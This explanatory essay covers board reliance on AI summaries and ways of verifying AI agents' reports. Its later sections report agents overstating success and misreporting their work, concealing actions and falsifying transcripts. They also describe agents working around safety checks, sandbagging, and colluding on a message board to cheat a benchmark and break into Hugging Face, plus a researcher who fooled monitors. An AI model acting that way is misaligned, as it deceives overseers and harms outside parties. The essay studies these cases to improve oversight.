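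DeNicola and colleagues, writing for PwC, make a similar case. Competitors' filings and market data can give directors a baseline that management didn't supply. AI can also compare years of old board papers and reveal trends that no single paper mentioned. At an event described in AICD's *AI and board reporting*, a director said he had given an AI breaking takeover news and public information about the company, then asked what the investor Warren Buffett would want to know. The AI based its questions on material that management could not have slanted.

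These benefits depend on what data the tool can access. Larcker and colleagues imagine a tool with access to all of a company's data but add that, for legal reasons, boards may not want unlimited access. They don't say what the limits should be. If executives set them, the tool may work very well on every subject except the ones they exclude.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents an economic model in which a chief executive with her own AI needs the board's advice less, so she has less reason to tell directors about her difficulties.

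In the model, the chief executive finds a possible deal and then learns whether she can assess it. If she can't, she can ask the board or privately ask an AI. The board gives better advice, but it learns that she needed help. A board willing to fire her will then do so, because her replacement would probably be more able. Shareholders know this when they decide how independent the board should be.

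Suppose the board's advice succeeds with probability *q* and the AI's with probability *k*. The chief executive earns a bonus *w* if the deal succeeds, keeping her job is worth *B* to her, and the board is willing to fire her with probability *π*. She will ask the board only if

*qw* + (1 − *π*)*B* ≥ *kw* + *B*

The left side is her expected payoff from asking the board, and the right side is her expected payoff from asking the AI and keeping quiet. Rearranging gives *π* ≤ (*q* − *k*)*w*/*B*. A better AI raises *k*, so shareholders have to choose a friendlier board if they want her to keep asking the board for advice. A friendlier board also makes her job safer, which lets shareholders pay her a smaller bonus. But the smaller bonus gives her less reason to seek good advice, so the board has to be friendlier still.

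For example, suppose the board's advice succeeds 60% of the time and the chief executive's job is worth 2.4 times the effort of finding a deal. Without AI, the model's formulas imply that the board is willing to fire her 50% of the time. If she gets an AI that succeeds 20% of the time, this falls to about 28%. She still asks the board in the end, so the damage comes from having the AI available rather than from using it. Shareholders lose because the board keeps more chief executives it should replace.

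Giving the board AI reverses only part of this. If AI raises the success rate of the board's advice from 60% to 80%, the board can be willing to fire the chief executive about 42% of the time. That is the same 20-point gain that her own AI gave her, but the smaller bonus still discourages her from asking for advice. Monitoring returns to its old level only if AI improves the board's advice by much more than it helps her. Even the old level was below the efficient level, because the board was keeping some chief executives it should have replaced.

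Ferreira and Li also consider an AI that sometimes lets directors discover the CEO's difficulty by themselves. This has no effect on how independent the board can be. When directors find out, they help with the deal and may fire her, exactly as if she had told them. Her choice of whether to tell them therefore matters only when they wouldn't have found out, and the possibility of discovery doesn't change what she chooses in those cases.

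That result depends on the board being unable to prove that she withheld something and punish her for it. Ferreira and Li accept that such a penalty would encourage her to speak, but they argue that strategic problems are too complex to specify in a contract. Their argument is more convincing for an acquisition than for a relief valve that failed its pressure test twice. They also find that AI can raise a company's value despite weaker monitoring if it makes the chief executive more capable.

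Ferreira and Li model an AI that privately advises the chief executive, not a board tool that managers configure. The persuasion model of safe and unsafe launches is closer to a slanted board summary. Ferreira and Li have not tested their predictions on real companies.

The hopeful and pessimistic views can both be right because they concern different information. A failed valve test leaves a certificate that a good search can find. A chief executive's doubts about an acquisition may not be written down anywhere, in which case directors will hear about them only if she is willing to share them.

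### ASIC v Bekier

An Australian case shows what can happen when executives don't pass on what they know. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, sued directors and executives of the casino operator Star Entertainment Group. On March 5, 2026, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found that two of the executives had breached their duty of care: Matthias Bekier, the former chief executive, and Paula Martin, the former top lawyer and company secretary.

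The case concerned two parts of Star's business. Star earned money from junkets, operators that bring wealthy gamblers to casinos. The largest, Suncity, had its own gaming room at Star. Star also let customers pay for gambling with China UnionPay bank cards, although UnionPay prohibited this. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* explains that Star disguised these payments as hotel and other expenses.

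According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), Bekier did not deal properly with a report by the accounting firm KPMG on weaknesses in Star's anti-money-laundering controls. He also failed to manage the risks of Suncity's gaming room or properly raise the card problem with the board. Martin failed to inform the board properly about the risks of dealing with Suncity. She was also involved in misleading Star's bank about the cards and did not tell the board.

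In June, Lee fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. He fined Martin A$400,000 and banned her for seven. ASIC notes that both have appealed.

Lee cleared all seven non-executive directors, the board members who did not work as Star's managers. Mallesons gives two main reasons. First, the information that reached the directors was not alarming enough to create a duty to investigate. Second, ASIC argued that reasonable directors would have taken particular steps, such as ending the junket arrangements, but Lee found some of them more drastic than the known risks justified. He also thought parts of ASIC's case relied on hindsight.

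In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (2026), Lee wrote that clearing the directors did not mean he endorsed how they had governed. With one limited exception, they had not pursued obvious risks with the rigor he would have expected. The result also depended on the claims ASIC chose to bring, so other directors shouldn't assume that the same conduct would always be lawful.

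The directors had argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that some important papers arrived only minutes beforehand. Lee rejected the argument because a board can control how much it receives and when. According to AICD, he compared the modern board pack to "an electronic publishing project" and suggested that long packs partly serve to protect the people who prepare them from criticism. Directors then read what looks important and assume that someone would have highlighted anything alarming.

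Lee saw nothing wrong with directors getting help from AI, but he objected to a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries without an agreed policy. He wanted boards to govern both management's use of AI to prepare papers and directors' use of it to digest them. Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) adds that Lee thought directors should be able to digest the papers without an AI summary.

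These remarks did not decide the case. The case did not involve an AI tool configured by management, and the misconduct took place years before AI summaries of board papers were common. It is useful evidence about how information reaches a board, but it gives little indication of how courts would treat a slanted AI summary.

An AI that read only Star's board packs could have helped directors cope with their length, but it could not have found facts that the executives left out. It also matters who runs such a tool, because Martin, who as company secretary might well have administered it, was among those who kept information from the board.

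### When directors may rely on management

Directors can't check everything, and Australian law doesn't require them to. They may rely on management's information without verifying it unless they know, or with reasonable care should know, of something suspicious. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *AI in the boardroom* lists three conditions for this reliance: a director must act in good faith, have reasonable grounds to think the source competent and reliable, and make her own assessment of the information. In practice, she must read a safety report critically but need not repeat the pressure test.

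Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, has a similar rule. Section 141(e) of its General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts, if the company chose the experts with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the experts' competence. Directors can lose this protection by ignoring warning signs.

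Delaware directors also have to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings major risks to their attention. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety. Directors who were never told about a problem may therefore still have to explain why they had no system for learning of it.

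Neither country's rule was written with AI summaries in mind. Both refer mainly to information from people, and Corrs argues that directors should look to the person or firm behind an AI system. A summary that the corporate secretary presents to the board may count as her report, but one from a director's own chatbot has no such person behind it. Larcker and colleagues say it is unknown how a director's own AI research affects her legal duties.

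If page 312 of a board pack mentions two failed valve tests at a plant but the AI summary doesn't, a court would probably ask why a director hadn't read the page. If managers left the tests out of the pack, she would have a better defense, but the board still wouldn't know about the failures and the plant would be no safer.

### A procedure for a board

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for using AI summaries in a boardroom. The procedure below draws on the events at Star and on the evidence about who should control analysts and their tools.

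A committee of non-executive directors, such as the audit committee, should own the tool. The company's technicians can host it so that confidential papers stay on an approved system, but the committee should control its settings and question logs, as it would under a contract with an outside analyst. Sharry and colleagues warn that a court may order a company to produce records of AI chats, so the committee's lawyer should decide how long to keep the logs. If the secretary's office runs the tool day to day, it should answer to the committee for that work.

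The board should also adopt a short disclosure policy. Managers should state which papers they used AI to write or shorten, and directors should tell each other which AI tools they used to read them.

**Originals.** The chair should first make the pack short enough to read. A director who needs two and a half minutes a page can read about 190 pages in eight hours, whereas a 600-page pack would take her 25. Background material can stay in the portal for directors to search. Every director should then read these documents in the original, before opening any summary:

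- papers that ask the board for a decision;
- letters from regulators, the outside auditor and the company's main banks, with the company's replies;
- internal audit reports that contain serious findings, and a list of overdue repairs or corrections;
- outside advisers' reports on major legal or safety risks, in the advisers' own words;
- serious complaints about senior executives, with names removed where necessary.

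The KPMG report at Star belongs on this list. When a report criticizes management, a summary by a manager or an AI is no substitute for the full report.

Before each meeting, directors should ask the same questions of every tool they plan to rely on, including any personal chatbot the policy allows.

| Question | What the answer should contain |
|---|---|
| Which records did you search? | Sources, dates, number of documents and exclusions |
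| What supports this statement? | A link to the page in the original |
| What bad news has arrived since the last meeting that isn't in the pack? | Failed tests, complaints, audit findings and official letters, with dates |
| What have outside advisers recommended, and what has management done about it? | Each recommendation, its deadline and its current status |
| What have we told regulators and banks about this, and do our own records agree? | The outside statement beside the internal record |
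| Which definitions or ratings have changed? | The figures under both the old and new versions |
| Who disagreed with management's recommendation? | Each person's role and reasons |

The software should produce the list of searched records automatically, because a model may describe its own search incorrectly. A tool that reads only the board pack can't answer the question about bad news outside the pack, and can check statements to a bank only if the pack includes the relevant records. If a tool can't answer a question, the director should get the answer from a person and note the gap.

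Broader access can create more work for directors. Larcker and colleagues expect AI monitoring to produce many red flags, and each credible one may oblige directors to investigate. The committee can limit the tool to records about the company's main risks, but it should see a list of everything excluded. An outside lawyer can search personnel files or privileged advice when the committee needs them. Planted findings can then show whether the tool reports bad news from the remaining records.

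When the tool contradicts management, as it sometimes will, DeNicola and colleagues suggest that directors take the difference to a designated manager, with rules for when to involve the chair. This works well for a misread figure. If the question is whether an executive hid something, the director should instead go to the committee chair, who can get the source record before the executive learns of the inquiry.

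The head of internal audit, whose staff check the company's own controls, should report directly to the audit committee. The committee should approve the appointment, pay and any dismissal of the head of audit. It should meet the head of audit without executives at least once a quarter and receive audit reports at the same time as management. Employees need a separate route to the committee, such as an outside hotline that sends complaints about executives straight to its chair.

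A reporting line to the chair is not enough if officers don't use it. Mallesons notes that Martin had a direct line to Star's chair, yet she told only the chief executive about some of the risks. The chair should hold regular private meetings with the head of audit, the top lawyer and the secretary, ask each of them what they have told the chief executive but not the board, and have the answers recorded in the minutes. An officer who hides something would then have to give a false answer, which is easier to prove and punish than silence.

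Internal audit can also help directors check the summary by numbering its reports and sending the list directly to the committee. Directors who receive a summary covering 11 of 14 reports will then know which three to ask for.

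## Checking an AI agent's account of its own work

An AI agent writes the account of its own work, whereas in a boardroom the managers who did the work are at least separate from the tool that summarizes it. Suppose an engineer at the chemical company asks an agent to move 4,200 valve test records into a new database. The agent works for three hours and runs several hundred commands. The engineer reads only its closing summary, which ends "All 4,200 records migrated and verified," and shuts down the old system. The agent did move 4,200 records, but its check only counted them. The records of sixty failed tests were in an older format, and their results are now blank.

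### How often agents' reports are wrong

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of those sessions. In 162 of the reports (37%), the agent made at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support, and 100 reports contained two or more.

To learn what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers separately studied 339 claims that the agent admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some fit more than one category.

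| Problem | Share of claims | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but had sent its changes to the wrong place | Whether the work reached its destination and covers every required case |
| Misreported observation | 13% | An agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14 | The full list or test output |
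| Faulty explanation | 12% | An agent blamed silent audio on one component without ruling out the others | A test that separates the possible causes |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" after a health check on the older version | Which version the check covered, and when |

Many of these agents had done real work and run real tests, so a user who asks for proof may get genuine proof of something other than what the agent claimed. This would happen if the engineer asked to see the record count.

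Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though half the cases took less than 5.6 minutes. These figures don't cover false claims that nobody challenged. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to log their work on public projects, so the rates may differ inside companies.

### Misleading accounts in METR's and Anthropic's records

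In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

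METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases collected for the report and afterward. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly went beyond its task and tried to avoid detection or conceal its actions. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that had erased the evidence would be less likely to appear on the list.

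The catalogue doesn't show how common such behavior is. METR chose 18 cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. That may only mean that Anthropic discloses more than its competitors. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to help score the incidents' severity, although seven of them came from that model's own system card.

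Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a math problem, when the correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491, so a user would have received the right number without learning that the tool was broken. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity and found that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, then relied on its own result. This looks like a mistake rather than a plan to deceive, but activity associated with deception appeared just after the model gave the answer, which suggests that it had registered the mismatch.

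Newer models seem to describe their work more honestly. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 as reporting that the model wrote dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of tests, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that this model falsely claimed less often than earlier models to have completed tasks.

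The same card describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases and some related ones made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, but a company whose agents produced a million responses a day could still see dozens of such cases daily. Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that told it to make false claims, if it judged the claims fairly harmless.

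### Self-attribution bias

The easiest way to check an agent's work is to ask it, in the same conversation, whether the work is correct and safe. This is also cheap, because the model has already processed the material. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that it can make the model a much worse judge. They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions in three formats:

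- **Fresh context:** the user pastes the action into a new conversation and asks for a rating.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's own earlier answer, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model takes the action and rates it in a single response.

In one experiment, the models wrote patches (changes to code) for real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. The models rated each patch for correctness, and the researchers ran the software's tests to see which worked.

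The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own patches in a fresh context, 0.92 when they appeared in a previous turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Its ratings of failing patches rose more than its ratings of working ones.

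The drop in score understates how many more bad patches the reviewer would miss. Suppose the ratings of good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width, and the user sets a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. A reviewer with a score of 0.99 would catch 95% of the bad patches, compared with about 63% at 0.92 and about 54% at 0.89.

In another experiment, the researchers planted comments in the code, disguised as notes from its maintainers, that steered the models toward insecure changes. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed the planted instruction. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as their own work. An agent that has followed a malicious instruction is therefore a poor choice to review the resulting code.

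In a simulation where an agent could forward confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite reversal was five to ten times less common.

In a fresh context, a model's average rating of a patch usually varied by less than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named that model as the author, named another model or named no one. The bias appeared when the structure of the conversation implied that the work was the model's own. An overseer who moves the work to a new conversation therefore probably doesn't need to hide who did it.

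Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it rated the risk of code didn't consistently reduce the bias either.

Khullar and colleagues don't know what causes the bias. They compare it to people's tendency to defend choices they have already made. The bias has effects like those of collusion, in which an AI system deliberately covers for itself or its copies, but it appeared in models that were very unlikely to be scheming. An agent's approval of its own bad work is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that it meant to deceive anyone.

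The experiments used short, simple tasks, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The bias appeared in all ten models, but not in every setting. It is uncertain how strong the bias is in current agents on tasks that take hours, but avoiding it only requires starting a new conversation.

### Why tests on other systems' work miss the bias

Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models, which can hide self-attribution bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, it scored 0.99 even if the conversation presented them as Claude's own. A developer who saw that result might conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh context. But when the agent reviewed patches it had written, the score could fall to about 0.9, and a threshold chosen during testing would let through far more bad patches than expected.

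Planted findings have the same weakness when an agent reviews itself. If the engineer plants a faulty import script to see whether the agent reports it, she learns how well the agent finds someone else's faults. She also needs to have the agent complete some tasks she can check independently, then rate its own results in the format she plans to use. Testing the agent on other systems' work can still reveal a problem, since Khullar and colleagues found some bias in such tests in computer-use scenarios, but a good score isn't enough to show that the agent rates its own work fairly.

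### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own evaluations

Developers sometimes let a model work on the tests used to evaluate it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results and fix problems. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, could influence the system designed to measure it. It added that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

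Anthropic didn't consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. It argued that models trained with its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals, and said it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. Relying on that lack of evidence is partly circular, because Opus 4.6 may have helped debug some of the evaluations that found nothing. The argument about training methods isn't circular, but it rests on a general expectation rather than a finding about Opus 4.6.

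Outside testing provided some evidence. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model for three working days and found no attempts to sabotage safety research, though it cautioned that a model might attempt sabotage very rarely or wait until it was confident it would not be detected. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found nothing egregious in preliminary work but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

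Critics thought this was too little. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that outside testers get only days, and reported that the policy analyst Peter Wildeford was also worried about how much of the evaluation Claude models had done. Mowshowitz wrote that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Even so, he thought he would probably have supported releasing the model after proper testing.

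A model with no hidden goals could also distort its own test score if its developers ask it to investigate only the results that look wrong. Suppose a safety test has 200 scenarios, and bugs cause 10 good responses to fail and 10 bad ones to pass, so the errors cancel out in the overall score. If the developers ask the model to investigate its failures, it fixes the bugs that caused the 10 false failures, and nobody looks at the passes. Every fix is legitimate, but the score is now five percentage points too high. Human engineers can make the same mistake. The developers could avoid it by also checking a random sample of passes, and could guard against a misaligned model by having a person or another developer's model review each fix.

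### Training models to confess

OpenAI's researchers are more hopeful about a model's ability to report on itself if it is trained to do so. Their *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method they tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, analyzes whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, the model earns a reward for an honest confession, and nothing it admits reduces the reward for its main answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers added this step to a quarter of the training.

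In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect training models to confess to work. A model with a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution will learn to cheat. A confession that hides the cheating might also fool the confession judge half the time, but the model can usually support an honest confession with evidence. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, they earn more reward on average than false ones.

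In one experiment, the researchers trained the model with a judge that was bad at counting words. When a task required 12-word sentences, the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge accepted the false counts. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more honest during training, and by the end they disclosed nearly every failure.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess an average of 4.4% of the time. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, not just of those that broke the instructions. If the model broke its instructions in half of its answers, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations. Most of the unconfessed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. The engineer's agent might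 likewise fail to confess if it believed that counting records was enough to verify them.

Barak and colleagues describe further limits of confessions. Additional training improved confessions on most tests but appeared to make them worse on a test for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay below a score that would have prevented its release. Confessions also follow a fixed format, so the model may answer its questions honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

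A small independent replication found another weakness. A researcher who posts as abhishuoza trained an 8-billion-parameter model to confess, then used system prompts to put pressure on it. The model's confessions stayed honest when it was told that a reviewer liked confident answers or that failures would count against it. When ordered always to claim full compliance, it confessed only about 3% of its failures. OpenAI's larger model might resist better, but an overseer who relies on confessions should find out who controls the system prompt.

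Training might also help uncover instructions that a model has been told to hide. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that researchers trained models on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. The models then admitted to hidden goals from their system prompts, even when instructed not to. This method requires retraining the model, which a company's board or an ordinary user can seldom do.

A model confesses in the same conversation in which it did the work, where self-attribution bias is strongest. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the model can still draw on internal information from when it did the work. They haven't yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately to its own actions than to another model's. Training that rewards admissions may overcome the bias, but a user can't assume that an ordinary agent has had such training. It is still worth asking any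 agent what it failed to do, but only an admission is useful evidence, as when asking a tool whether it is biased.

### A procedure for checking an agent's work

For a small task that is easy to undo, reading the summary may be enough. If an error would be costly, the user should take the following steps:

1. **Protect the log.** Before the agent starts, set up its software to record every action, test result and chain of thought on a computer that the agent can't reach. Agents sometimes get into systems where they don't belong, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.
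2. **Define the finished work.** Write down what the result must include. The engineer's list would say that every test in the new database must have the same date and result as in the old one.
3. **Ask for evidence.** Have the agent link each claim to an entry in the log and list what it didn't check. An honest report on the valve records would say that the number of records matches but that the agent hasn't compared the results.
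4. **Start a fresh context.** Open a new conversation and paste in the original request, the changed files, the log and the report. Don't continue the agent's conversation or include its assurances that everything is fine.
5. **Use a different reviewer.** A fresh context removes the cue that causes self-attribution bias, but a copy of the same model may share the agent's misses. A strong model from another developer is usually a better choice.
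6. **Check each claim.** Ask the reviewer to go through the report one claim at a time and quote the part of the log that supports or contradicts it.
7. **Verify the decisive facts directly.** Have a person or an ordinary program check anything that can't be undone. The engineer should compare the results in both databases before she shuts down the old one.

AI reviewers appear to catch many more unfaithful claims in agents' reports when they check claims one at a time. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* tested two ways of using GPT-6 Astra as a reviewer. When the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of its warnings were correct. A detector that used the same model to extract each claim and compare it with the records caught 87%, and 91% of its warnings were correct. If 37% of reports contained exactly one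 false or unsupported claim, the simple request would miss that claim in about 15% of all reports, and the detector would miss it in about 5%. The researchers warn that the detector may share errors with their own annotations, so its real performance could be lower.

Preventing deletion of the log is not enough. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if the monitoring had also covered notes and brainstorming, which is a good reason to record an agent's chain of thought. Recording it may become less effective, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in their reasoning.

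## Investigating an AI company with its own model and reports

An engineer can check one agent's report by reading its log. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so they used OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model.

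### The attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Many of the tasks cannot be solved this way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

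OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but some found that they could leave messages for one another in shared internal software. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the hidden codes without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any code obtained by cheating. METR concluded that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer never checked transcripts, so the agents could have earned full marks with the codes they already had.

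### The terms

OpenAI agreed to the investigation on July 29. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the behavior. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also set the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13. The agents had been leaving each other messages since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until July 19, but activity outside the set dates was out of scope. The scope also excluded the origins of the behavior in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's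 own investigation and planned repairs.

The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of those subjects. OpenAI says that one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant that observation was. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood had no mandate to check either statement, though both may well be true.

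OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed at most 30 verbatim quotations from the agents' chain of thought. The private version had more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They also made changes in response to OpenAI's comments on structure, emphasis and tone. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text.

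METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 at the usual prices. METR is funded by donations and says that several AI companies have given it similar free access.

The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found many of them forthcoming. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.

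### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators received the records in stages.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

To estimate coverage, they drew 100 messages at random from OpenAI's copy of the message board and had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and the model found the writers of only 3 of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and found the writers of 25% of them. The true share was probably a little higher, because the search missed some matches.

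The investigators wrote in their draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them a larger set of transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for every agent that had used the message board during the attack. This time the model identified the likely writers of 99 of the 100 messages. With one failure in 100, up to 4.7% of the writers could still be missing. Many transcripts also had gaps or ended early, so the estimate for activity is only a little over 90%.

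The additional records changed the investigators' account of what had happened. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the team learned how the agents had divided up their work only on the third visit, and understood much of it only on the last day. Until then, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of some project, but it was the name of an agent that had given the others hundreds of assignments.

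OpenAI had chosen the earlier set by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. This seems a reasonable way to find the worst conduct, and METR's account contains no sign that OpenAI meant to hide anything. But it was bound to favor the agents that carried out the break-in over those that had organized the cheating beforehand. If the investigators had stopped after two days, as they first planned, their published report would have used a minority of the evidence and left out the main organizer.

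Their coverage test also has limits. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test shows only that two of the company's records agree. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained control of some of the systems around it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but can't rule it out. The agents also used a few other channels, which appear to have carried little of their communication. The agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts, though the cases METR found were small and easy to recognize.

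### How the model read the transcripts

The investigators wrote their own instructions for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave them more control than a director usually has over a board's tool. Their main method had four steps:

1. They described a behavior to look for, such as deceiving people or thinking about warning a human. They ran 12 of these searches, or sweeps, over the full set of transcripts.
2. The model went through every transcript in sections, listed the entries that showed the behavior, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
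3. Another copy of the model read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked up the context in some transcripts, and wrote a summary of what it had found.
4. The investigators read the summaries and checked selected passages themselves.

The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final results from three of the 12 sweeps.

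METR says that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, and rough arithmetic supports this. If the average transcript had 2 million tokens, the full set would contain about 2 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read it. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, the model could process the same text in under seven minutes. This supports using some AI model, but METR doesn't say whether it could have used another developer's.

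### Errors, sympathy and possible deception

One of METR's three reasons to doubt the model's work is ordinary error. While preparing an early chart, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for one behavior missed several cases that the investigators knew about from other work. METR believes that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Better instructions helped somewhat.

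The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent recounted this without making clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive, and METR calls its account "substantially misleading." When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first one might have made the behavior sound *too* concerning, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board and might have believed that the project's owner had also approved.

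The second opinion, which an overseer would normally expect to correct the first, came from the same source and favored the attacker even more. METR did not see either agent plainly lie and has no specific evidence that they played down the deception on purpose. A shared tendency to accept the reasons an agent gives would explain both answers.

METR also couldn't rule out deliberate deception. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had joined other agents in activity they knew was out of bounds, and reading about that cooperation might have led the analysis agents to protect the agents they were studying. The investigators caught no specific lie but weren't confident they would have noticed one. Greenblatt thought they had no strong reason to expect sabotage from these models, but warned that this might not be true in later investigations.

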